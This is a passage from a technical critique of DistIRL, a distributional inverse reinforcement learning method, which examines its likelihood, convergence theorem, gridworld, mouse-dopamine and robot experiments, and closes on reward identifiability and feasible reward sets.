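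If $q_\phi$ is a reward law, DistIRL produces a point estimate of that law without estimating how wrong it might be. Estimating that error would require a posterior over $\phi$. The KL term wouldn't supply the prior for that posterior, because it measures how far each reward law is from a standard normal, not how plausible the law is.

### How the scale of the loss sets the width

If $q_\phi$ is a posterior after all, the likelihood needs closer attention. A probability distribution over demonstrations has to sum to 1, so the full likelihood is

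$$p(D \mid r) = \frac{e^{-V(\pi, r)}}{C(r)},$$

where $C(r)$ is the sum of $e^{-V}$ over all the demonstrations the expert might have given. Wu and colleagues drop $C(r)$ on the grounds that it doesn't depend on $r$, but in general it does.

Suppose the demonstrations consist of one choice between actions A and B, and the learner takes each half the time. Let $d$ be the reward for A minus the reward for B. For $d \ge 0$, $V$ is 0 if the expert chose A and $d/2$ if the expert chose B. Then $C = 1 + e^{-d/2}$, which is 2 at $d = 0$ and 1.37 at $d = 2$. If the expert chose A, the full likelihood is 0.5 at $d = 0$ and 0.73 at $d = 2$. Without $C$, both values of $d$ have a weight of 1, so the choice of A is evidence against a preference for B but not evidence for a preference for A over indifference. In this example, the full likelihood is that of a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 1/2$.

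Without $C$, the result is a generalised posterior, also called a Gibbs posterior. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, proposed updating beliefs with a loss function in this way when no true likelihood is available. For the dominance loss, the formula is

$$q(r) \propto p_0(r)\,e^{-\eta V(\pi, r)} .$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much the loss counts relative to the prior. As *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2023) explains, ordinary Bayesian inference is the case in which $\eta = 1$ and the loss is the negative log-likelihood. For other losses, the analyst has to choose $\eta$. If two rewards have equal prior probability and losses of 0 and 0.05, the reward with the lower loss has a posterior probability of 0.51 at $\eta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\eta = 100$. Setting $\eta = 100$ corresponds to a weight of 0.01 on the KL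 term. Changing the units of reward can have a similar effect, because $V$ changes with the units while the prior's standard deviation stays at 1.

The amount of data also has a different effect. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) describes $\eta$ as controlling how fast information accumulates as more data arrive. This makes sense when the loss is a sum over observations, such as the negative log-likelihood of a Boltzmann-rational expert. But $V$ compares two distributions, so copying every demonstration ten times leaves it unchanged. With a fixed $\eta$, more data can make the estimate of $V$ more accurate but don't increase its weight relative to the prior. Unlike a posterior, which should narrow wherever the data are informative, a reward law needn't narrow as data accumulate.

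*Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) describes an algorithm that tunes the learning rate $\eta$ so that the posterior's intervals contain the target at the stated frequency. In one test in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), this kind of calibration achieved the desired 95% coverage at every sample size. SafeBayes, another method for choosing $\eta$, tended to set it too high, which made its intervals too narrow, sometimes severely. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) explains that without calibration, the posterior's probabilities can't serve as betting odds.

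It isn't clear how to apply these methods to DistIRL. A Gibbs posterior's target is the value that minimises the expected loss, but many different rewards can have $V = 0$, so its intervals may have no single target to contain. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* infers the learning rate from held-out data, but in offline IRL we can hold out only choices, not rewards.

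*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) distinguishes belief posteriors from decision posteriors, which describe a randomised choice under a given loss. It concludes that loss-based updating gives Bayesian beliefs only for the log loss. By that standard, $q_\phi$ might help someone choose a policy, but a 90% interval from it wouldn't mean a 90% probability that the reward lies inside.

### A solution that ignores the demonstrations

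If the learned reward law equals the prior at every state and action, the KL term is 0. The algorithm adds up the same number of rewards for the expert and the learner, all from the same distribution, so their returns have the same distribution and $V$ is also 0. Neither term can be negative, so this solution minimises the reward objective for any set of demonstrations and any policy. All actions then have the same CVaR, and the entropy bonus makes the learner choose at random.

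Limiting the range of rewards doesn't prevent this, because the permitted distribution closest to the prior can still apply to every state and action. Calculating $V$ separately for each fixed reward function would prevent it, because some functions drawn from the prior favour the learner, which would make the average of $V$ positive. The problem therefore comes from how DistIRL simulates returns.

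The difference in means that DistIRL replaced can be negative, so it favours a reward that separates the expert from the learner. Suppose the expert always turns right and the learner turns right half the time. The reward for turning left has the prior as its law, and the reward for turning right is normal with mean $x$ and standard deviation 1. Including the KL term, the two objectives for $x \ge 0$ are:

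- For the difference in means, $-x/2 + x^2/2$, which has its minimum at $x = 0.5$.
- For the dominance violation, $0 + x^2/2$, which has its minimum at $x = 0$.

If the learner adapts its policy to the mean reward with an entropy bonus of weight 1, the first objective leads to $x \approx 0.40$, and the learner turns right 60% of the time. The second leads to a reward of 0, and the learner still turns right half the time. Truncating the difference at 0 removes the incentive to make the expert's behaviour look better than the learner's.

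In practice, training may not reach this solution. It starts from random network weights, so some actions initially seem better than others. If the learner adopts an action that the expert avoids, $V$ can become positive, and the reward step corrects the reward. When the KL term has a small weight, it pulls only weakly back towards the prior, and 5,000 iterations may be too few for it to have much effect.

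Sampling error may also help separate the expert from the learner. An estimate of $V$ from a finite number of returns is usually positive even if the two distributions are identical, because only positive differences count. With one return from each distribution and a standard deviation of 1, the average estimate is 0.56. If the expert's mean return is 1 higher, the average estimate is only 0.20, although the true $V$ is 0 in both cases. Noise thus creates an incentive to separate the two distributions. It also creates an incentive to reduce the variance of returns, whether or not the true reward law is narrow. Both effects shrink with more samples. With 100 returns from each distribution, the average estimate for identical distributions is about 0.09.

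DistIRL's results may therefore depend on the KL weight, the number of simulated returns and when training stops. Wu and colleagues vary the risk measure and the number of demonstrations, among other choices, but not these three settings.

### What the simulated returns leave out

At each state the expert visited, the algorithm samples an action for the learner, gives that action a reward, and moves on to the expert's next state, without ever simulating where the learner's action would lead. Wu and colleagues present this as their way of working offline.

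In the maze, suppose the expert turns right and collects its reward at the right-hand port, while the learner turns left. The algorithm records a reward for the learner's left turn but places the learner in the right-hand corridor, because that is where the expert went next. If only reaching a port is rewarded, both simulated returns include the right-hand port's reward. The loss is then 0, even though the learner would have gone to the other port. More generally, if rewards depend only on the state, the simulated returns have the same distribution for every policy. The reward law can distinguish the expert from the learner only by assigning a reward to the turn itself. Such a reward might reproduce the expert's turns in this maze but lead a mouse the wrong way if someone moved the ports.

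The critic only partly makes up for this. It can learn the consequences of the expert's actions from recorded transitions, but the recordings don't show what follows an action the expert never took. If the critic uses the expert's next state in place of the missing one, it learns the wrong consequences for that action. Otherwise, it has to extrapolate from other actions.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they also treat the rewards of different state-action pairs as independent, which ignores spatial and temporal dependence. Suppose ten rewards each have variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because some days are better than others. Their sum has variance $10 + 90 \times 0.2 = 28$, compared with 10 if they were independent. To reproduce this return variance, a model with independent rewards would need a variance of 2.8 for each reward instead of 1. Wu and colleagues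 leave joint reward distributions to future work.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The earlier version of the paper left convergence analysis out of scope, but the conference version proves several results. For $K$ iterations with a step size proportional to $K^{-\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1, let $G_K$ be the expected squared length of the reward objective's gradient, averaged over the iterations. The main result for the reward is

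$$G_K = O(K^{-1}) + O(K^{-\sigma}) + O(K^{-(1-\sigma)}).$$

The gradient tends to 0 on average, so the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to $\phi$ no longer improve the objective to first order. The bound shrinks fastest when $\sigma = 1/2$, and halving it then takes four times as many iterations. Companion results show that the error in the policy's log-probabilities also tends to 0, as does the average error of the risk-sensitive Q-values relative to those of the best policy for the current reward law.

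The proofs assume a finite set of actions, bounded rewards, and reward laws that change smoothly with $\phi$. The risk measure has to give a higher value to a return that is always higher, increase by $c$ if every return increases by $c$, and change by no more than the largest change in any return. CVaR satisfies these conditions. The proofs also require the reward objective to be smooth and the bias in its estimated gradient to be at most proportional to the error in the Q-values.

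The smoothness assumption can fail. In the example of two ports with equal means, $V$ is 0.40 times the absolute difference between the standard deviations, so it has a kink where the standard deviations are equal. The analysis also doesn't cover continuous actions, which the simulated robots have.

Wu and colleagues describe convergence to a stationary point as the strongest guarantee available without assuming that the reward model is convex, but a stationary point may not be the true reward law. If the objective is smooth, setting every reward law equal to the prior also gives a stationary point, so the theorem can't rule out that solution. The bounds don't include the number of demonstrations or their coverage. More iterations bring the algorithm closer to a stationary point, but they don't show that the demonstrations were sufficient to identify the reward law.

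The theorem also treats risk differently from the algorithm. Its recursion applies the risk measure at each step,

$$Q(s,a) = M\big(r(s,a)\big) + \gamma\, M\big(Q(s',a')\big),$$

and then repeats this for the future. The algorithm instead estimates the distribution of the total return and takes its CVaR once. Wu and colleagues describe the measure in their proofs as nested, meaning applied step by step, but some of their definitions apply the same symbol to the total return.

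The two criteria agree for the mean but can differ greatly for CVaR. In the earlier ten-visit example, with a fresh draw at each visit and $\alpha = 0.05$, the CVaR of the total return was about −6.5. Applying the measure at each step instead gives ten CVaRs of −2.06, which sum to −20.6. This total is lower because good rewards at some visits can't offset bad rewards at others. The best policy under the theorem's criterion can therefore be much more cautious than the best policy under the algorithm's.

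## How well the learned reward laws did in experiments

Evidence that DistIRL finds the true reward law has to come from experiments, because the convergence theorem does not show this. Wu and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld, on recordings of mice and on simulated robots. As AVRIL's results showed, a method can predict behaviour fairly well even when its reward distribution is badly wrong, so high scores for the learned policy are only indirect evidence about the reward law.

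### A reliable goal and a risky one

The gridworld has 25 cells and two goals, in the top-right and bottom-right corners, equally far from the starting cell on the left edge. The top-right goal gives a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the bottom-right goal gives a more reliable reward. Wu and colleagues trained a risk-averse expert on these rewards and recorded ten trajectories, nine of which ended at the bottom-right goal.

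From these ten trajectories, DistIRL identified both goals as rewarding and found the variance at the top-right goal. A Bayesian IRL baseline estimated the mean rewards reasonably well, apart from some spuriously high ones in the lower-left corner, but missed the variance. A reward posterior isn't meant to match the random variation in a reward, so the baseline didn't fail at its own task by missing it.

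This is the most direct test of a learned reward law, because Wu and colleagues set the true one. But the expert's choices alone don't explain the result. The implementation keeps rewards between 0 and 2, while rewards drawn from the true law fall outside that range about 32% of the time. Within the range, a law can have mean 1 and variance 1 only if it gives 0 half the time and 2 otherwise. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is then 0, the same as for a goal that always gives 0. An expert who maximises this measure would be indifferent between the two goals, so something other than its preferences, such as the prior or the dominance loss, must favour one law over the other.

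The usual prior, a standard normal, also has the same variance as the risky goal. A useful control would be an expert who avoids a goal because its reward is reliably low. If DistIRL also learned a high variance for that goal, the gridworld result would be much weaker evidence that the method can recover variance from demonstrations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method recovers a reward distribution compatible with the demonstrations under its prior, its family of distributions and its loss, and don't claim it is the only one.

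### Mice and their dopamine

The second dataset comes from mice exploring an arena without explicit rewards. It describes their behaviour as sequences of short movements called syllables, such as grooming or sniffing. Wu and colleagues treated the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action, which gave ten states and ten actions. They inferred reward laws from 159 sequences and compared them with dopamine fluctuations recorded at the same time in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in selecting actions.

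DistIRL with skew-normal reward laws had the highest correlation between mean inferred reward and mean dopamine, at around 0.3. Its reward laws were also closer in Wasserstein distance to the dopamine distributions than the Bayesian baseline's were. A straight-line fit with that correlation would account for about 9% of the variation in mean dopamine. If the correlation came from 100 independent state-action pairs, its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.11 to 0.47.

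Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same mice that gives some support for using dopamine as a stand-in for reward. In that study, a simulated agent reproduced the mice's transitions when dopamine served as its reward. However, a long-standing theory holds that dopamine signals a prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted expected return from the new state, minus the expected return from the old one. If a mouse fully expects a drink worth 1.5 and gets it, the error is 0, although the reward is 1.5.

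The simulated agent doesn't show which account is right. Adding the change in expected return to every reward leaves the best behaviour the same, so an agent could learn the same transitions from prediction errors as from rewards. The spread may be a better stand-in than the mean, because prediction errors for a given transition vary exactly as much as rewards do if the mouse's expectations stay fixed. But expectations can change during a recording, and measurement noise adds variation. Dopamine is therefore a reasonable independent check on the inferred rewards, but a poor substitute for the true reward law.

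The Wasserstein distance used to compare the shapes also depends on the units of reward, which behaviour doesn't determine. If the dopamine signal were scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a standard normal prior would be fairly close to it before any learning, so the prior's distance would be an informative baseline. The dopamine distributions often have several peaks, but a skew-normal law can have only one. Using the default risk measure also means assuming that mice care only about the worst 5% of returns.

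The data support the conclusions that the inferred mean rewards are modestly related to dopamine and that DistIRL's reward laws resemble the dopamine distributions more than the baseline's do. This is weaker than Wu and colleagues' conclusion that behaviour alone can reveal detailed features such as the variability of dopamine release. Counts of how often each syllable follows another would also be a useful baseline, since in this model they contain all the information about the mice's choices.

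### Robots with rare penalties

The robot experiments simulate three machines, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. At each step where HalfCheetah runs faster than a threshold, it loses 70 points with probability 0.1. Hopper loses 50 points and Walker2d loses 30, with the same probability, at each step where they lean too far. Wu and colleagues trained risk-averse experts with a CVaR objective, gave each method ten demonstrations, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

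The experiments compared DistIRL with behavioural cloning, Offline ML-IRL and ValueDICE. Offline ML-IRL, by Zeng and colleagues, learns a model of the transitions. ValueDICE imitates how often the expert visits each state and action, without such a model. The table shows each method's average return and standard deviation for two of the robots.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,540 ± 44 | 892 ± 3 |
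| DistIRL | 3,469 ± 59 | 886 ± 1 |
| Behavioural cloning | 2,828 ± 281 | 346 ± 1 |
| ValueDICE | 1,259 ± 78 | 260 ± 10 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 826 ± 231 | 192 ± 56 |

DistIRL's policy reached 98% of the expert's score on HalfCheetah and 99% on Hopper, where its lead over the other methods was especially large. On Walker2d it scored 1,526 ± 148, while the expert and the other methods scored between 240 and 1,478.

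The comparison favoured DistIRL, however. Its policy step used CVaR, the same kind of risk measure that had shaped the expert, while the other methods had no information about the expert's attitude to risk. Offline ML-IRL was also at a disadvantage because its transition model came from data gathered under risk-neutral rewards. Wu and colleagues attribute its low scores to the resulting mismatch, so the test shows how Offline ML-IRL performs with poorly matched transition data.

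An average return also gives little information about the worst outcomes. In HalfCheetah, the penalty lowers the reward by an average of 7 points per step, so even a risk-neutral agent would have a reason to avoid it.

### Choosing the wrong risk measure

Wu and colleagues also ran DistIRL on HalfCheetah with different risk measures. Smaller settings make CVaR and VaR more cautious, but Wang's measure becomes more cautious as its setting increases. For normally distributed returns, Wang's measure equals the mean minus the setting times the standard deviation, so negative settings reward risk-taking.

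| Setting | CVaR | VaR | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,540 ± 44 | 3,539 ± 77 | 2,670 ± 731 |
| 0.5 | 3,384 ± 151 | 3,423 ± 114 | 2,850 ± 1,221 |
| 0.9 | 2,851 ± 690 | 3,082 ± 523 | 3,439 ± 314 |
| −0.5 | – | – | 1,755 ± 13 |
| −0.9 | – | – | 445 ± 2 |

The unrounded score for CVaR at 0.05 is 3,539.74 ± 44.26. Although this is the default setting, the score matches the expert's in the main comparison, not DistIRL's 3,469 ± 59. The CVaR score also matches DistIRL's HalfCheetah score in the test with fewer demonstrations.

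DistIRL scored 2,851 with CVaR at 0.9 and 2,670 with Wang's measure at 0.05, both of which are nearly risk-neutral. Behavioural cloning scored 2,828, about the same as DistIRL with CVaR. DistIRL's scores varied widely between seeds with both risk measures, but on this robot much of its advantage over behavioural cloning seems to depend on choosing a suitably cautious risk measure.

With Wang's measure at −0.9, the score fell to 445, an eighth of the best result. Wu and colleagues conclude that the exact measure matters little as long as it isn't too far from the expert's preference. The score of 3,082 with VaR at 0.9 doesn't fit that conclusion easily, because this measure favours risk more strongly than Wang's at −0.9. VaR at 0.9 is the return that a policy exceeds only one time in ten, which for normal returns is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations.

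Recorded demonstrations don't include the expert's attitude to risk, and without rewards an analyst can't produce a table like this one to choose a setting. Wu and colleagues list learning the risk measure from demonstrations as future work.

### Did DistIRL learn the penalty?

The robots' true reward laws are also known, because Wu and colleagues specified the penalties. The learned rewards lie between −10 and 10, so they can't represent a penalty of 30 to 70 points at its true size. They could still preserve its size relative to ordinary rewards, which would be enough for a policy based on CVaR if the entropy bonus is scaled to match.

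The shape is harder to reproduce. A one-in-ten chance of losing 70 points has a skewness of −2.67, where the negative sign means a longer lower tail. A normal law is symmetric, so its skewness is always 0, and a skew-normal law's skewness stays between −1 and 1, at least before the implementation limits the range. Of the families that DistIRL uses, only a list of quantiles could match the penalty closely.

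Wu and colleagues instead compared return distributions on HalfCheetah, using 200 trajectories. DistIRL's distribution was close to the expert's in its mean, variance, skewness and tail weight, while the Bayesian baseline's errors grew for the higher moments. DistIRL's estimated mean return had a correlation of 0.92 with the true mean return.

This correlation supports using the learned rewards to rank behaviour similar to the expert's, but it ignores scale and would be the same if every estimate were a tenth of the true return. Close agreement between return distributions is also weak evidence about individual rewards, because sums of many independent draws tend towards a normal distribution whatever the distribution of each draw. If the penalty could occur on 100 steps, the skewness of its total would be only −0.27. A reward law with the right mean and variance but the wrong shape could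 therefore produce almost the same returns.

### Which parts of the method matter

Another HalfCheetah test used right-skewed random rewards and a risk-averse expert. Wu and colleagues varied three components: whether each reward is a distribution or a fixed value, whether the critic estimates quantiles or only the mean, and whether the reward loss measures dominance or compares means. They rescaled the scores from 0 for the worst configuration to 1 for the best.

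| Reward | Critic | Reward loss | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Quantiles | Dominance | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| Law | Mean | Dominance | 0.67 ± 0.31 |
| Law | Mean | Means | 0.33 ± 0.01 |
| Law | Quantiles | Means | 0.22 ± 0.02 |
| Fixed value | Mean | Means | 0.22 ± 0.00 |
| Fixed value | Quantiles | Means | 0.00 ± 0.01 |

The dominance loss made the largest difference. Replacing it with mean matching lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.22 with a quantile critic, and from 0.67 to 0.33 with an ordinary critic. The quantile critic helped only with the dominance loss. With mean matching, it lowered the score by 0.11 for reward laws and by 0.22 for fixed rewards.

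Three components with two options each make eight configurations, but the table has six. The two missing ones combine a fixed reward with the dominance loss, and they could have been tested because returns can vary even under a fixed reward. Without them, it isn't clear whether DistIRL's advantage requires learning a reward law or comes mainly from comparing whole return distributions. The rescaling also hides the size of the differences. Raw scores of 3,400 and 3,500 would become 0 and 1, and so would scores of 400 and 3,500.

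Wu and colleagues use the reward law with an ordinary critic and mean matching to represent Bayesian IRL, and the fixed reward with a quantile critic to represent RIZE. Both configurations score low, which shows that removing parts of DistIRL makes it worse on this task. But ValueWalk, QVIRL and the full RIZE algorithm each learn rewards in their own way, so we can't tell from these scores how well they would do.

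### Fewer demonstrations

Wu and colleagues repeated the tests with penalties using smaller sets of expert trajectories.

| Trajectories | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,540 ± 44 | 886 ± 1 | 1,526 ± 148 |
| 5 | 3,441 ± 58 | 889 ± 20 | 1,291 ± 759 |
| 3 | 3,502 ± 92 | 893 ± 14 | 1,144 ± 231 |
| 1 | 3,238 ± 340 | 749 ± 113 | 1,152 ± 181 |

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, DistIRL scored about as well with three demonstration trajectories as with ten. Even with one, it scored higher on both robots than behavioural cloning did with ten. Its scores on Walker2d were less stable, and with five trajectories the standard deviation was more than half the mean. The test didn't measure whether the reward laws stayed accurate with fewer demonstrations.

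### Rewards without randomness

Wu and colleagues also tested DistIRL on versions of the three robot tasks without random penalties, using D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot data. The correct reward law in these versions has no spread, so the scores measure only how well the method learns a policy.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 12,175 ± 91 | 3,512 ± 22 | 5,384 ± 52 |
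| DistIRL | 7,779 ± 228 | 3,411 ± 42 | 4,570 ± 305 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 11,231 ± 585 | 3,347 ± 238 | 4,201 ± 638 |
| ValueDICE | 4,935 ± 2,836 | 3,073 ± 539 | 3,191 ± 1,888 |
| Behavioural cloning | 623 ± 56 | 3,236 ± 46 | 2,822 ± 979 |

On HalfCheetah, DistIRL reached 64% of the expert's score and Offline ML-IRL reached 92%. DistIRL was slightly ahead on the other two robots, but by less than Offline ML-IRL's standard deviation. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues report that DistIRL reaches 11,239 ± 539 on HalfCheetah when it has as much data as Offline ML-IRL, which would close the gap. They don't say what kind of data this was. Extra expert demonstrations would probably help DistIRL more than the mixture of expert and mediocre behaviour that Offline ML-IRL used to learn its transition model.

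The HalfCheetah scores for Offline ML-IRL and the expert match those that Zeng and colleagues published, which they averaged over six seeds using 5,000 expert demonstrations, but the scores for behavioural cloning and ValueDICE don't. The March 2024 version of Zeng and colleagues' paper lists 4,472 ± 2,836 for behavioural cloning, 1,125 ± 959 for ValueDICE, and 623 ± 56 for CLARE, a different offline IRL method. DistIRL's lead over behavioural cloning is about 7,200 points if behavioural cloning scored 623, and about 3,300 if it scored 4,472.

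Zeng and colleagues released their code, but DistIRL appears to have no public code or independent replication as of October 2026. Either could help resolve the mismatched HalfCheetah scores and fill in the two missing configurations.

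## What demonstrations cannot determine

Public code and more experiments could settle how well DistIRL performs, but not every question about what an expert wants, because different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour. In the maze, an endless log of turns determined the difference between two discounted payoffs but not their sizes. Every MDP has a similar ambiguity, and researchers have worked out its exact extent for some models of the expert.

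### Two reward functions, one behaviour

Suppose a mouse can be in its nest or at a feeder next to it. At each step it can stay where it is or move to the other place, and it receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays at the feeder and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying at the feeder forever gives a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The best return from the nest is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, because the mouse must first spend a step moving to the feeder.

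Now assign any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With a potential of 0 for the nest and 10 for the feeder, the rewards and optimal Q-values become:

| Choice | Original reward | Original Q-value | New reward | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nest, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
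| Nest, move | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Feeder, stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Feeder, move | 0 | 8.1 | −10 | −1.9 |

The original reward describes a mouse that likes being at the feeder. The new one describes a mouse that enjoys going there, gets nothing from being there and hates to leave. Under both rewards, the Q-values of staying and leaving differ by 0.9 at the nest and 1.9 at the feeder, so a Boltzmann-rational mouse with $\beta = 1$ leaves the nest 71% of the time and stays at the feeder 87% of the time.

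The added terms cancel along a trajectory. For example, a round trip from the nest gains 9 on the way out and loses 10 one step later, which is worth 9 after discounting. Over an infinite trajectory, the added terms sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state and so can't affect any choice. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this change, known as potential shaping, preserves the optimal policies of every MDP.

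The new reward doesn't preserve the return distribution. If half the runs start at the nest and half at the feeder, the best policy's return from the nest is 9 under both rewards, but its return from the feeder falls from 10 to 0. The CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ therefore falls from 9 to 0, and the worse half of the runs now starts at the feeder.

### How much remains open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy. Their expert maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness with weight $\lambda$. This leads to the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\lambda$ and Q-values that include the bonus. They assume that the analyst knows the transitions and the expert's policy $\pi$ exactly, as if from unlimited data. For any function $v$ that gives each state a number, the reward

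$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

leads to exactly the policy $\pi$, and no other rewards do. The function $v$ is then the expert's best expected return from each state, including the bonus.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer, since $n$ states and $k$ actions have $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one per state, which makes two in the example of the nest and the feeder.

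If $v$ is 0 everywhere, each action's reward is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of its probability. For a mouse that leaves the nest 71% of the time, with $\lambda = 1$, leaving earns −0.34 and staying earns −1.24. These rewards describe a mouse that considers only its next move. According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods tacitly assume such an expert.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that the Boltzmann-rational expert leaves the same things undetermined. If rewards depend only on the state and action, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity. If they can also depend on the next state, behaviour reveals only their average over next states. Suppose a step towards a door earns 1 if the door opens and −4 if it jams, and the door jams one time in five. The average is 0, so the mouse behaves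 as if the step earned nothing. Once someone repairs the door, the step earns 1 every time, but the mouse's earlier behaviour doesn't reveal this.

A perfect optimiser's demonstrations reveal even less about the reward. In the maze, it would turn right every time whether the right port was worth 1.5 or 150. A Boltzmann-rational mouse sometimes turns left, and how often it does so shows how much more the right port is worth than the left.

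Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same result in use. This holds when the expert is Boltzmann-rational, the learner will act in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded, and only expected return matters. It no longer holds when the environment changes. Suppose the nest's exit is blocked, so the mouse stays where it is when it tries to leave. Each attempt earns 0 under the original reward. But if the analyst has stored the shaped reward as a table of states and actions, each attempt earns 9, and the learner will keep trying to leave forever. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards can depend on the next state, a reward that perfectly fits the old behaviour can have any expected value in the new environment wherever the transitions differ.

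### What a second environment adds

Recordings from a changed environment can remove much of the ambiguity. Suppose the same mouse also runs a second maze, in which the right port is two moves away instead of three. Two endless logs would give

$$0.81\,r_{\text{right}} - 0.9\,r_{\text{left}} = 0.315 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9\,r_{\text{right}} - 0.9\,r_{\text{left}} = 0.45 .$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $0.09\,r_{\text{right}} = 0.135$, so the right port is worth 1.5 and the left port 1. The example assumes that only the ports carry a reward. Cao and colleagues prove that, without such an assumption, two environments still determine the reward up to an added constant under two conditions. The expert must have the same reward in both, and the transitions or discount factors must differ enough that only a constant change of potential can look the same in both.

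With finite data, a small difference between environments gives only an imprecise estimate of the payoff. If $\beta = 5$ and the analyst has 100 runs from each maze, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 0.09. Dividing by 0.09 gives a standard error of about 1 for the right port's payoff. If the port in the second maze were ten moves away, that standard error would fall to about 0.18. The analyst also has to know $\beta$, because otherwise the two mazes determine only the ratio of the payoffs.

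A deadline can have the same effect within one environment. On the last step there is no future to consider, so choices depend only on immediate rewards. With one move left and no final reward, the mouse in the nest would move half the time under the original reward and more than 99.9% of the time under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations with a deadline determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the analyst knows any final reward, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

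An offline analyst can't arrange a second maze or a deadline, but a road closure or a change of shift in the existing records might serve instead, as long as the expert's goals stayed the same.

### The set of all compatible rewards

One response to ambiguity is to use a rule to pick one representative from the family of rewards consistent with the demonstrations. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a least-squares representative and gives guarantees for estimating it from finite data. This makes the target precise, but the expert's own reward may be a different member of the family.

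Another response is to keep the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal. For a mouse that always turns right in the maze, the set contains every pair of rewards with $0.81\,r_{\text{right}} \ge 0.9\,r_{\text{left}}$. This includes (0, 0), because any behaviour is optimal when both rewards are zero.

Computing the set requires knowing where the other actions lead. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, point out that offline data may never show this, even in unlimited quantity. They ask only that the expert's policy be optimal from the starting states, so its behaviour in places it never visits doesn't matter. But the consequences of the actions it rejected still do. They therefore replace the feasible set with two others:

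- The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that fit under every transition function consistent with the data.
- The super-feasible set contains the rewards that fit under at least one.

The true feasible set lies between the two bounds, which are provably the tightest that can be learned from the same data. The table shows three candidate rewards for a maze in which the mouse has always turned right.

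| Candidate reward | Analyst knows the maze | No record of any left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Left port 1, right port 1.5 | Fits | Might fit |
| Left port 100, right port 1.5 | Ruled out | Might fit |
| 0 for every recorded action, −1 for any other | Fits | Certain to fit |

If the demonstrations include no left turns, they don't show where a left turn leads. It might lead to a dead end, so a reward function that values the left port at 100 could still fit the expert's behaviour. It might instead be a short cut to the right port, so even the true reward function might not fit. Only a reward function that rewards copying the expert is certain to fit.

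This is an instance of a general result, which Lazzati and colleagues call "a bitter lesson". If the only data come from an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, every reward in the sub-feasible set gives that action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. This is because an untried action might lead to the same next state as the expert's, in which case only the immediate rewards would differ. Suppose the mouse crosses a cold corridor, with a reward of −0.2, to reach the better drink, while the left corridor is warm. The true reward then can't be in the sub-feasible set, because it gives the expert's choice a lower immediate reward. Recordings of the expert alone therefore can't establish that it gave up immediate reward for a later gain, although learning about such trade-offs is often the reason for using IRL instead of copying the expert.

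A second dataset of exploratory trajectories solves this problem if it includes the rejected action and that action leads somewhere different. The number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the desired accuracy, because the expert's choices are deterministic and one visit to each state on its path reveals them. But the transitions are random, so halving the error requires about four times as many exploratory trajectories.

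Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, PIRLO, allows for sampling error by widening the super-feasible set and narrowing the sub-feasible one. With high probability, it correctly classifies any proposed reward as compatible, incompatible or undecided. An analyst could run this check on the output of AVRIL or any other IRL method, although it works only for finite sets of states and actions. They demonstrated it on recordings of motorway driving.

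### Demonstrators who fall short

If a feasible set assumes that the expert behaves perfectly, it excludes the true reward as soon as the expert makes a mistake. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead give each demonstrator a declared limit $\epsilon$ on how far its expected return can fall below the best possible. They keep the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit. Each limit is a linear constraint, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but cannot enlarge it.

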